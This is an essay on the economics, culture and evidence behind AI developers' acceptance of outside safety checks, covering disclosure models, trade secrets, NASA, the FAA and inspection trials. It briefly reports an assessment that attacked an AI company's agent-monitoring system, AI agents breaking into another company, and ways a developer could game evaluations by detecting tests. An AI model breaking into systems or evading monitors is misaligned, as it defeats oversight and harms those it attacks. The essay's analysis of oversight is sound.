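Managers sometimes withhold information that would move their company's share price, even when disclosing it wouldn't affect future earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that they can do this because outsiders often can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a company with bad results can pass for one with no results to report.

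Suppose 50 of 100 companies have test results, and quality is still spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 50 untested companies have an average quality of 50. Among the tested companies, T/2 have results below the cutoff T and stay silent, and their average quality is also T/2. Buyers cannot tell these companies from the untested ones, so they pay every silent company the average quality of the combined group. At the cutoff, that price equals T.

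T = (50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) / (50 + T/2)

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, which gives T ≈ 41. A tested company with a result of 30 doesn't disclose it and sells for $41.

Now suppose that 90 of the 100 have results. Ten untested companies remain, and 0.9T tested ones fall below the cutoff.

T = (10 × 50 + 0.9T × T/2) / (10 + 0.9T)

This simplifies to 0.45T² + 10T − 500 = 0, so T ≈ 24. Silence looks worse when nearly every company has been tested, so companies with middling results disclose them. But the number that conceal results hardly changes, from about 21 in the first case to 22 in the second, because more companies have results to conceal. Even if 99 companies in 100 were tested, those with results below about 9 could still conceal them.

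It therefore matters whether the public knows that a test took place. If the test is confidential, the developer learns the results, but outsiders can't tell whether there was a test at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a developer might report on an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access close to that of its own staff. One is to announce only that the assessment took place, which would at least stop the developer from passing as untested.

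Claiming trade secrecy can hide bad results in the same way. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two models by letting the cost of disclosure vary between companies and assuming that each company alone knows its own cost. Having no results is then equivalent to facing an infinite cost. Buyers can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or valuable secrets, so companies with bad results benefit when others have real secrets.

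Bertomeu and colleagues also caution that disclosure costs don't always keep companies silent. If very bad outcomes are common enough, buyers may assume the worst of silent companies, and every company may disclose despite the cost. When they fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found many disclosures of bad news, which a single fixed cost would not explain. Smith suggests that managers may disclose bad news because they want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits for withholding it. These forecasts come from companies that answer to shareholders, so the pattern may not carry over to safety tests.

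### When a company would rather not know

The discussion so far has taken as given whether a company has results. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) examined why sellers acquire information at all. He found that sellers who can choose what to reveal have too much incentive to investigate, because they can advertise good news and hide the bad.

The earlier example shows how large this incentive can be. When half the companies have results, an untested company sells for $41. If it gets tested and may hide a bad result, it can expect about $59 on average, because it gets $41 if the result is below 41 and the full value if it is above. Being able to test and hide a bad result is worth about $17. If the law instead required every company with results to publish them, buyers would know that a company that published nothing was untested, so it would sell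 for $50, the overall average. A tested company would also get $50 on average, so even a cheap test would waste its money.

A rule that forces companies to publish their test results can therefore discourage them from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that firms learn more about their products' dangers when they may keep their findings private, and that society could sometimes be better off as a result. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reaches the related conclusion that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result when sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate.

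This objection applies to requiring disclosure while leaving testing voluntary. It is much weaker if the law also requires testing, as it does for drugs. It also rests on the assumption that information only changes the price. Shavell distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that makes a thing more valuable, and a safety test often makes a product more valuable because the company can repair what it finds. A developer that expects to fix its safeguards has a reason to test them even if it must publish the result.

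### Lawsuits, release dates and share sales

Liability can give a company a reason not to look for defects in its products. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care, and a report describing a defect makes that failure easier to prove. Confidentiality agreements offer limited protection. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They worry that voluntary assessments leave companies that cooperate more exposed than those that refuse. Ignorance isn't a complete defense, though, since courts can also consider what a careful company would have discovered.

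Polinsky and Shavell found that under strict liability, a company gains nothing by keeping its product's danger secret, because it must pay for the harm the product causes however careful it was. This is true only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the company can pay, and both conditions might fail in a very large AI disaster.

Penalizing companies for silence may not work as intended either. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) reports Dye's 2017 finding that larger damages for withholding information can lead to less disclosure, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent company's product. The same review describes a model by Albert Choi and Kathryn Spier in which higher damages improve social welfare when they deter only some of the companies that would hide bad news, so the theoretical results are mixed.

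In a race to release a model, delay adds to the cost of a check. If being a few weeks late costs a company as much as the check itself, the total cost in the first example rises from $10 to $20, and the cutoff rises from 20 to 40. A developer can avoid much of the cost of delay by arranging assessments that don't hold up a launch. In March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Neither assessment was a condition for releasing a new model.

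Refusing can also delay a company's research. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Nobody can show that an earlier outside check would have prevented it, but an outside check by METR did find previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

A planned share offering can make a company more or less willing to allow an outside check. *Not Only What But Also When*, a model of when managers release information, predicts that managers about to issue debt or equity will disclose earlier because they care more about the short-term price. A favorable outside report would be valuable then. But American securities law makes a company liable if the registration statement for its shares omits important facts that it had to include, and a damaging report is hard to leave out. A company that expects a bad report therefore has a reason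 to delay the check until after the sale.

Outside checks also take up staff time, though this is a smaller drawback. Engineers have to answer questions, lawyers have to draft agreements, and security staff may have to vet and escort the visitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that much of this resembles hiring a new employee, and they suggest contract templates and a single liaison to reduce the work. They expect the burden to fall more heavily on the evaluators, who have far fewer people.

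### Where companies have a point

The most serious objection to outside checks is that they could expose trade secrets. A rival that stole a model's weights would get a model that was enormously expensive to train, and it could learn a good deal even without the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A description of a new training method could therefore save a competitor a lot of money. Even detailed output probabilities, which help evaluators get reliable results from fewer runs, can reveal part of a model's structure.

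Other industries have procedures for showing confidential material to outsiders. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away. Before a merger closes, the companies may put sensitive information in a "clean room" that logs who looks at it. An AI developer could likewise bring evaluators on site, give them company laptops and screen whatever they take out. Charnock and colleagues argue that this is safer than remote access, which an attacker can exploit by stealing the evaluator's credentials.

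Someone who spends months at a developer will still remember how its engineers approach problems, and possibly things they overheard that were unrelated to the assessment. But the developer's own employees know far more and may be able to move straight to a competitor.

Secrecy can protect a company from lawsuits as well as from competitors. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may keep training data private partly to defend themselves against copyright claims. The data may also contain personal information, which is a good reason to restrict who sees it. But fear of a justified lawsuit is no reason to keep an evaluator out, and secure rooms won't remove that fear.

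Dangerous findings need a different remedy. Vetted evaluators can work with hazardous material under secure conditions and leave it out of what they publish. Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer remove sensitive information but not unfavorable conclusions, and having the evaluator say whether a deletion matters to the report's findings. Someone still has to rule on disputed passages, and evaluators and developers were still negotiating this in 2026.

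They also suggest that a developer could have an exit clause allowing it to withdraw before the findings appear. This would concede too much to developers, who could publish good reports and withdraw before bad ones appeared, much like the tested companies in Dye's model. If outsiders knew from the start that the assessment was under way, withdrawing would at least look suspicious.

Some evaluators work for several developers, as METR has for Anthropic and OpenAI, so a developer may also reasonably worry that they will reveal its confidential information to a competitor. Nondisclosure agreements help, and so would a waiting period before an evaluator could take a job with a competitor. The American rule that Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners working for a bank they examined. That keeps the hope of a job from biasing the examination,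 but an AI developer would need a rule covering jobs at its rivals.

A waiting period also doesn't help when an organization visits two developers in the same year. The organization could use separate teams, but few people are qualified to staff them, and it would lose some of the benefit of comparing companies. Developers could ask to approve individual evaluators, as countries do with international nuclear inspectors, though a developer might use that power to keep out its sharpest critics.

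Poor tests are also a problem. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside methods vary in quality and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. A test meant to detect whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may only measure general knowledge of microbiology. A developer can reasonably ask to correct factual errors before publication and to publish a reply. Accreditation could eventually screen out incompetent evaluators, but it requires agreement on what counts as competent work, and the science is still new.

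The missing standards affect developers' own tests too, so they are a weak reason to rely on those tests alone. Outside tests are also weak partly because developers restrict access, and a developer that does so is partly responsible for the shallow findings it complains about. During the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

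### Tests that protect both sides' secrets

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and a high score will no longer mean much. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for the need to protect both parties when each wants to withhold something the other needs.

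They compare it with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran their emission controls properly only during the test. Volkswagen could program this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own computers. It could even give evaluators one version and customers another. A unique identifier for each version would make such a switch harder, and need not reveal anything about how the model works.

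Most evaluators send their questions through the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but outsiders have no good way to confirm that they don't. The designers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, dealt with this by testing OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and holding back the fully private set.

The security measures that reassure developers can make this worse. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging what evaluators do on site and monitoring whether they stay within the agreed scope. A developer could use the same logs to see which questions an evaluator plans to ask and which employees she has talked to.

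Bucknall and colleagues discuss three ways to protect both sides:

- A trusted intermediary could see everything and tell each party only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to find someone they trust.
- Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model earned a particular score while keeping its weights secret. The auditing proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer see the whole test, and they knew of no existing way to prove that a developer was not recording an evaluator's questions.
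- A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read it. The developer could put in the model, the evaluator could put in the questions, and only the score would come out. An early demonstration worked only for benchmarks, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture, though not its weights.

Letting developers see more of an evaluation could also make it more useful. After an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behavior if it had known their plans. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could give evaluators more information and access without seeing the tests. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but their findings would be more independent.

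These technical methods suit tests with fixed questions and measurable answers. They can't replace interviewing the engineer who runs a monitoring system, or searching incident reports for something nobody thought to ask about. Because these evaluations are voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms for protecting the test questions can decline the test.

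## What engineers and founders believe about outsiders

In 2015, Oracle's security chief told customers to stop looking for flaws in the company's code, when many of Oracle's peers were already paying people to find flaws in theirs. These companies faced similar hackers and sold to similar customers, so incentives don't easily explain why they behaved so differently. Sociologists and historians have looked for part of the explanation in what people in the industry believe about government, critics and their own abilities. The evidence is uneven. One sociologist spent ten years studying a single decision at NASA, while the most famous essay on Silicon Valley's beliefs involved no fieldwork.

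### Where the distrust of government came from

In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron argued in 1995 that Silicon Valley had combined the beliefs of two groups that were enemies in the 1960s. Hippies around San Francisco wanted freedom from corporations, the military and social convention, and some expected new media to bring down both big business and big government. Conservatives wanted to free business from the state. By the 1990s, *Wired* magazine was promising both kinds of freedom and printing the views of Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, with little criticism. In the version of the ideology that Barbrook and Cameron thought was winning, regulation only got in the way of entrepreneurs. They countered that computing had depended on public money at key moments in its history.

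In *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Schneider (2023) asked Richard Barbrook what evidence he and Andy Cameron had used for "The Californian Ideology" besides *Wired*. Barbrook said they had been too busy setting up a master's course in London to do their own research in the Bay Area, so they relied on books, magazines and the internet. Their essay is therefore poor evidence of what the industry's engineers thought, though it is a decent record of what the industry's favorite magazine was printing.

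Fred Turner, a Stanford professor, did much more research for *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, using archives and interviews to follow the people around Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*. He separates the New Left, which marched and organized to change politics, from those he calls the New Communalists, who gave up on politics and put their hopes in technology and a change of consciousness. Tens of thousands of young people set out to found communes between 1967 and 1970, and Brand created his catalog of tools for them. In a 2017 interview, *Don't Be Evil*, Turner traced Silicon Valley's belief that technology is always a force for good to this communal movement. He also said that engineers don't know how to take part in a public debate except by building infrastructure.

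Turner told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that the technology world of the 1940s shaped the hippies, who later made a shift to computers that was already under way seem legitimate. Many readers had taken him to mean something closer to the reverse, that hippies gave us the internet, as Brand himself claimed in *Time* in 1995. Much of the 1940s technology world was military research, so the industry's distrust of government has roots in government-funded laboratories.

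These histories help explain why founders might resent a regulator, but much less why a company would shut out a graduate student who has no government power, only a browser extension. California can't be the full explanation either, since Microsoft, based in Washington State, also forbade customers to publish benchmarks.

### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the policy analyst Adam Thierer makes the most careful case for leaving technology companies alone. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. In his view, society can deal with other problems if and when they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators have to satisfy officials before they proceed.

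Part of his argument is that nobody can prove a new product will never hurt anyone, so a rule that demands such proof favors products already on sale. Officials who imagine the worst case also tend to overlook what people lose when a product is blocked, because those people don't know what they missed. Many of a technology's harms and benefits only become clear when people use it. In the meantime, injured customers can sue, prosecutors can charge fraud, and unhappy users can switch to a competitor.

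Thierer predicts that precaution would bring fewer services, lower quality, higher prices and slower growth. His main example is the internet. The Manhattan Institute, introducing an interview with him, credited the internet's rapid progress to deliberate policy choices. Thierer would extend the same freedom to drones, driverless cars and 3D printing. But the internet is only one example, and nobody can test what would have been lost under stricter rules in the 1990s.

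The argument remains influential. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, cites Thierer to support its claim that lawmakers' instinct to legislate usually "outruns its justification." *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, an Emotional AI Lab paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, objects that policymakers have begun to treat any precaution as Luddism.

Thierer's case is strongest for harms that are small, visible and easy to compensate, and weaker when the harm is permanent or the victims can't find out what caused it. He also argues only against requiring the government's permission, which is one kind of outside check. Lawsuits and competition work only if somebody discovers the harm and can tell other people about it, so a company that forbids benchmarks or closes researchers' accounts interferes with the remedies Thierer wants to rely on. Outsiders also need access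 to the product to make the compelling case that he would accept as grounds for stopping it.

### The belief that only builders understand the product

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studies people whose job was to bring outside criticism into technology companies. It draws on fieldwork at industry meetings and workshops, and on interviews with 17 people at firms with more than 1,000 employees and large offices in California. Two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties, and the rest had some responsibility for ethics. Most had strong technical backgrounds. The interviewees were probably more sympathetic to critics than the average engineer, and they spoke several years before ChatGPT appeared.

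Metcalf and colleagues describe how confidence in technical skill can turn into a reason to ignore outsiders. People in the industry believe it is a meritocracy, where success shows ability, and they assume this ability carries over to other subjects. They assume, for example, that a team that can build a social network can also work out what the network does to its users. Engineers become the judges of which harms are realistic because they know what the software can do. They can then dismiss a worry that seems technically far-fetched, and a critic who gets a technical detail wrong loses credibility on everything else.

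Engineers and founders can easily dismiss members of Congress. In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users didn't pay, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." The industry's speed gives them another reason to dismiss officials. In Tech Policy Press' *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley*, the political scientist Dave Karpf says people who claimed the internet moved faster than the rest of society also told government not to regulate what it couldn't understand.

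The belief is partly right, because someone who has never seen a system's code will miss things that are obvious to the people who wrote it. But knowing how a product works is different from knowing what it does to the people who use it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and for under 1% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers did not need the code to find this out. Metcalf and colleagues cite the case when they write that companies tend to leave biases unfixed, even ones their own research has found, until someone challenges them in public.

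Some insiders question the assumption that product teams know best how to define and solve problems. One interviewee at a social media company said his job was to counter it. When his team met outside researchers, it spent much more time asking questions than pitching ideas.

### How companies turn criticism into procedure

Companies often respond to outside criticism by making someone responsible for it. According to Metcalf and colleagues, nearly all their interviewees gave outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. After a scandal such as Cambridge Analytica, a company appoints someone to "own" ethics, and that person has to turn the criticism into something colleagues can use. One interviewee had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening business customers.

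Some translation is necessary, since a sales team can't tell from the declaration which contracts to refuse. But part of the criticism can get lost in the process. Suppose critics say that a company makes money by keeping people online longer than is good for them. The ethics team can't change how the company makes money, so it writes a checklist for designers. Designers fill it in, and the company can now say it has dealt with the ethics of its product, even though it still pays and promotes people for increasing the time users spend online.

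A senior research leader said in an interview that if staff see an ethics process as a pointless roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to." Employees' annual reviews reward revenue, product launches and clicks, and the ethics staff kept discussing how to include some measure of ethics. At industry workshops, speakers routinely presented ethics as a form of self-regulation that would help keep the government from intervening.

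Companies also learn from a lopsided set of examples. They study one another's public disasters and copy the responses, but they rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Metcalf and colleagues call the result "blinkered isomorphism," because companies become alike and share the same blind spots. An outside investigator who could compare several companies' private decisions might notice what each had missed.

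The study doesn't show whether any of these procedures made products better or worse, and its authors thought it was too early to tell. It also doesn't clearly separate cultural motives from financial ones. One executive worried that a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed ethical rules its competitors ignored, which is an ordinary commercial concern.

### How risks disappear without anyone hiding them

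In December 1985 the sociologist Diane Vaughan was invited to write a paper about secrecy in organizations. A month later the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan was still looking for a topic when she came to study the case, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, appeared in 1996. Psych Safety's piece of the same name calls it a ten-year historical ethnography, meaning that Vaughan reconstructed the workplace's habits from its records.

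Vaughan found that managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules before the Challenger launch. Their mistake had developed over several years, through a process she called the normalization of deviance. The presidential commission and the press had instead blamed managers for knowingly overriding their engineers under pressure to keep to a schedule.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers did not expect hot gas to reach them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They investigated, relied on heat-resistant putty for extra protection, and calculated that a ring could lose even more material and still seal the joint. The next flights came back safely, which seemed to prove them right. Erosion had at first been a sign that the design was failing, but engineers now expected some of it. When they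 later found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* points out that repeated fixes to the shuttle's O-rings seemed to work, so NASA came to see the rings as an acceptable risk. On the eve of Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold, but by then NASA expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

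Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" to explain why nobody elsewhere in the organization corrected the mistake. NASA divided the work among several centers and contractors, so each group had only part of the information. Engineers summarized their findings for managers, who summarized them again for their superiors, and doubts were lost in the process. A senior official might read that the rings were an acceptable risk without learning how the standard for "acceptable" had changed. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds that groups tended to keep information to themselves and to explain away unwelcome test results.

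An outside check may not solve this problem. Congress had already created an external safety panel for NASA after the Apollo fire of 1967, but the panel depended heavily on NASA for information. If an auditor asks employees whether they are concealing anything, they will honestly answer no. The auditor would learn more by comparing the original safety requirements with the raw records of what happened later.

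Before Vaughan's book, many social scientists blamed the Challenger disaster on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to put harmony ahead of doubt. Astronomy magazine explains that the engineers who gave the warning worked for an outside firm, Morton Thiokol, and that NASA staff may have stereotyped them as outsiders. But they weren't entirely outsiders, because their firm had built the boosters and approved the earlier flights. They had helped to establish the habit that they finally questioned.

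Vaughan studied one disaster in detail, so her work can show how NASA came to normalize risks, but not how often organizations do this and get away with it. Metcalf and colleagues thought technology companies could be more prone to normalizing risks than NASA was. NASA had at least defined losses it would not tolerate, such as the loss of life or of a mission. In 2019 the researchers saw no equivalent limit at technology companies, where a popular motto was "fail fast, fail often."

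### What happens to people with bad news

Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in aviation and healthcare, sorted organizations into three types by how they handle information. People in pathological organizations hoard or distort information to protect themselves, people in bureaucratic ones protect their department and its rules, and people in generative ones care most about the mission. IT Revolution's *Westrum’s Organizational Model in Tech Orgs* dates the typology to 1988, and software managers now use it widely.

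| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people put first | Their own power | Their department's rules | The organization's mission |
| What happens to someone with bad news | Managers punish her | Managers neglect her | Managers train people to speak up |
| What people do after a failure | Look for a scapegoat | Apply the rules to those responsible | Find out why it happened |

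DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide for software teams, uses a version of this table. Westrum based the typology on case studies and some systematic research, and cautioned that the link between culture and safety needed more study. The types also overlap in practice. When Facebook closed the New York University researchers' accounts, the decision looked like punishment to the researchers, but the employees who made it could have believed they were enforcing a privacy rule.

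Westrum was mainly interested in employees, but his question also applies to outsiders. A company may treat bad news very differently depending on who brings it. Several AI developers pay researchers who report ordinary security flaws but offer no public reward for reporting jailbreaks. Asking how a company treats a particular kind of bad news therefore makes more sense than labeling the whole company.

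### How regulators come to depend on makers

If builders know the most about a product, regulators face a practical problem. John Downer's *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) examines how the FAA deals with it. He used government reports, earlier research, correspondence with engineers, and a colleague's interviews with British regulators.

He begins with a test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. Somebody has to decide how many birds to use, how heavy they should be and where they should hit. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots, although airliners may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. It argued that a slower bird strains the fan blades more, because each blade cuts off a larger slice. The pilots' union doubted this. No rulebook can settle such a dispute, so the FAA needs people who know how fan blades behave.

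Most of those people work for manufacturers, so the FAA delegates checks to some of the manufacturers' own engineers, who usually have 15 to 20 years of experience. At first they were meant to handle routine work while the FAA designed the tests and wrote the standards. As aircraft became more complicated, they took over more of the test design and standards writing too. When Boeing developed a new flight management system for the 747-400, the FAA delegated practically all the certification work on it, because its own staff didn't know the system well enough to contribute.

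In 1980 there were about three of these engineers for every member of the FAA's certification staff, and by 1992 there were eleven. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, concluded in 1993 that the FAA was delegating between 90% and 95% of its regulatory activities.

According to Downer, the FAA still has an important job in judging the people who judge the aircraft, which he calls second-order regulation. It can learn which engineers are careful and which would put their careers ahead of an awkward finding. He also found this practice in British defense, where a regulator said that one organization could have some groups he "wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others he would trust with safety-critical work.

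Downer considers the objection that these engineers have a conflict of interest. Official reviews mostly dismissed it because manufacturers want safe aircraft too. Accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, for example, ruined the DC-10's reputation, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. But Downer notes that manufacturers also face intense pressure to sell new designs, and that someone who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. He still concludes that the FAA has few alternatives.

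The 737 MAX crashes made this conclusion harder to accept. Almond, writing in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, called for closer supervision of manufacturers' appointees, and for better staffing and training of the FAA engineers who oversee them. A statement to the Senate Commerce Committee described the delegation system as broken and cited a letter from three unions asking for changes. Trust can also cause problems in day-to-day operations. In *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, Mills and Reiss (2017) found that the FAA needs airlines to trust it enough to report their own mistakes, but that such trust can also lead regulators to miss warning signs. In their example, an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying planes that had missed required inspections for cracks.

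Some dependence on manufacturers is probably unavoidable, but Downer's own figures suggest that much of it was a choice. The number of manufacturers' engineers rose by 330% between 1980 and 1992, while the FAA's certification staff grew by only 31%. A 2004 review found that 43% of the FAA certification engineers whose records it examined had received little or no technical training directly related to certification. Congress could have paid for more staff and training.

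Aviation regulators also have an advantage that most others lack. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), Downer argues that we can know airliners are reliable, but can't know the same about nuclear reactors, because manufacturers change their designs slowly and airlines fly so many planes for so long that hidden faults come to light. An AI developer that replaces its main model every few months builds up much less experience with any one version. Its regulator would have to rely more on the judgment of the people who made the model.

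### Does culture explain the resistance?

Carmakers, an older and more conventional industry, also resisted outside checks, which suggests that neither hippie ideals nor a belief in technical merit is the main reason technology companies do. After Ralph Nader criticized the car industry's safety record in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee. In a 1983 case, the Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag.

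Drug makers also fought their regulator, even though they employed many scientists who were used to having their work reviewed. In the late 1960s the FDA moved to take Upjohn's combination antibiotic Panalba off the market because of its dangers. Upjohn went to court to keep selling it.

J. Scott Armstrong used the case to test how much a person's role affects such decisions. For *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), he asked groups of people, mostly management students, to act as the board of a drug company in Upjohn's position. None of the 57 groups in the basic version of the exercise withdrew the drug. When Armstrong described the decision to other people in a questionnaire, 97% called it irresponsible. The role-players had no real patients or profits at stake, but acting as the board was enough to lead them to this decision, without years of absorbing a company's culture.

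Leaders of the early aviation industry pushed for federal regulation through the Air Commerce Act, even though aviation's pioneers were at least as daring as software founders. Passengers were afraid of crashing, and one airline could hardly reassure them alone when any other airline's crash would frighten them again. Software companies never had that problem, so incentives explain the difference much better than personalities do.

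Programmers also review one another's work all the time. At many companies an engineer can't add code to a product until a colleague has read and approved it. Open-source projects such as Linux publish their code and accept corrections from strangers. Such review can miss serious flaws. One called Heartbleed sat for two years in OpenSSL, a security program whose code anyone could read, before researchers reported it in 2014. Even so, people who accept corrections from strangers every day can't have a general objection to outside scrutiny. But the scrutiny they are used to is of code, by other programmers who usually can't stop a product from going on sale.

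People who work on AI may be more open to outside checks than this history suggests. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that the leading AI companies should commission third-party audits of their models. The researchers had chosen whom to invite, and agreeing didn't commit anyone to an audit. The statement also didn't specify who would pick the auditor or what the auditor could see, two points on which companies and evaluators tend to disagree. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers simply dislike being checked.

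Incentives therefore explain most of the resistance, but culture helps explain which outsiders a company takes seriously. Security researchers could prove their point by breaking into a system, and engineers respected that. A sociologist who says that a product is bad for teenagers cannot demonstrate the harm in the same way. Money may also play a part, because a flaw that lets in thieves usually costs the company more than a sociologist's complaint.

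Culture may also explain why companies with similar incentives behave differently. Oracle handled bug reports differently from its peers, and IBM let customers publish benchmarks when Oracle and Microsoft did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company with a slow product has more reason to ban speed tests, whatever its managers believe.

Culture most clearly helps explain how people miss a danger they would have wanted to know about. NASA's managers had nothing to gain from losing a shuttle, so incentives alone would have made them want to hear that the O-rings were failing. Fines and lawsuits can discourage a company from hiding a risk, but they do much less about a risk its employees have stopped noticing. To find such a risk, a company needs someone who took no part in the earlier decisions and can see the original records.

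## Does inspection make things safer? Experiments and natural experiments

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, which can make a useless inspection look effective. A fair test therefore requires random selection of workplaces for inspection, or something close to it. A few regulators have chosen workplaces effectively at random because they had too few inspectors to visit them all. Elsewhere, researchers have had to rely on cutoffs that determine which workplaces are inspected, or on the timing of inspections.

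An outside check can improve safety in four ways:

- An inspector finds a fault and the company fixes it.
- Companies fix faults before anyone visits, because they fear a fine or bad publicity. This is deterrence.
- A visit makes managers and staff pay more attention to safety, including to things the inspector never looks at.
- Published results help buyers choose safer products, which gives makers a reason to improve them.

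Inspectors need access and skill to find faults, but the results can stay private. Inspection deters companies only if it carries a penalty they know about, and it helps buyers only if they can see the results.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 uninspected firms of similar size in the same industries and regions. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to their matched firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals (converted from the paper's log scale) of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

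The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, instead of the logs employers must keep. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them. An inspection can then appear to cause injuries that the firm has only started to record. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after regulators imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few plants for poor recordkeeping.

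The finding of "no detectable job loss" is fairly strong, but the evidence on sales is weaker. According to Levine, the data were compatible with anything from a 0.5% fall in employment to a 5.8% rise, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. For sales, the range was from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

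Levine told Congress that his team had analyzed the inspections "the way scientists analyze a clinical trial." Reviewers who summarized the paper for the US Department of Labor did not accept the comparison. The researchers never had the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Some of those firms may have been on the agency's list but not been inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The reviewers rated the evidence "moderate," though they noted that injury trends at the two groups of firms had been similar before the inspections.

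### Why a larger lottery gave a smaller number

The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery whose records also showed which workplaces had not been chosen. Each year from 1999 to 2014, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with high injury rates. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and OSHA's software chose that many at random.

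Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the study, reported results for 13,251 establishments in the lotteries of 2001 to 2010. Those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries, meaning injuries that kept someone off work. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. Researchers conventionally want fewer than 5, and Arnold Ventures called the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

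*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published paper, sounds much more favorable. It reports that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%. The figures are compatible because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3% | Effect of being chosen, whether or not an inspector came, over four years |
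| 4% | Effect on chosen workplaces that inspectors actually visited, ignoring visits to workplaces that were not chosen |
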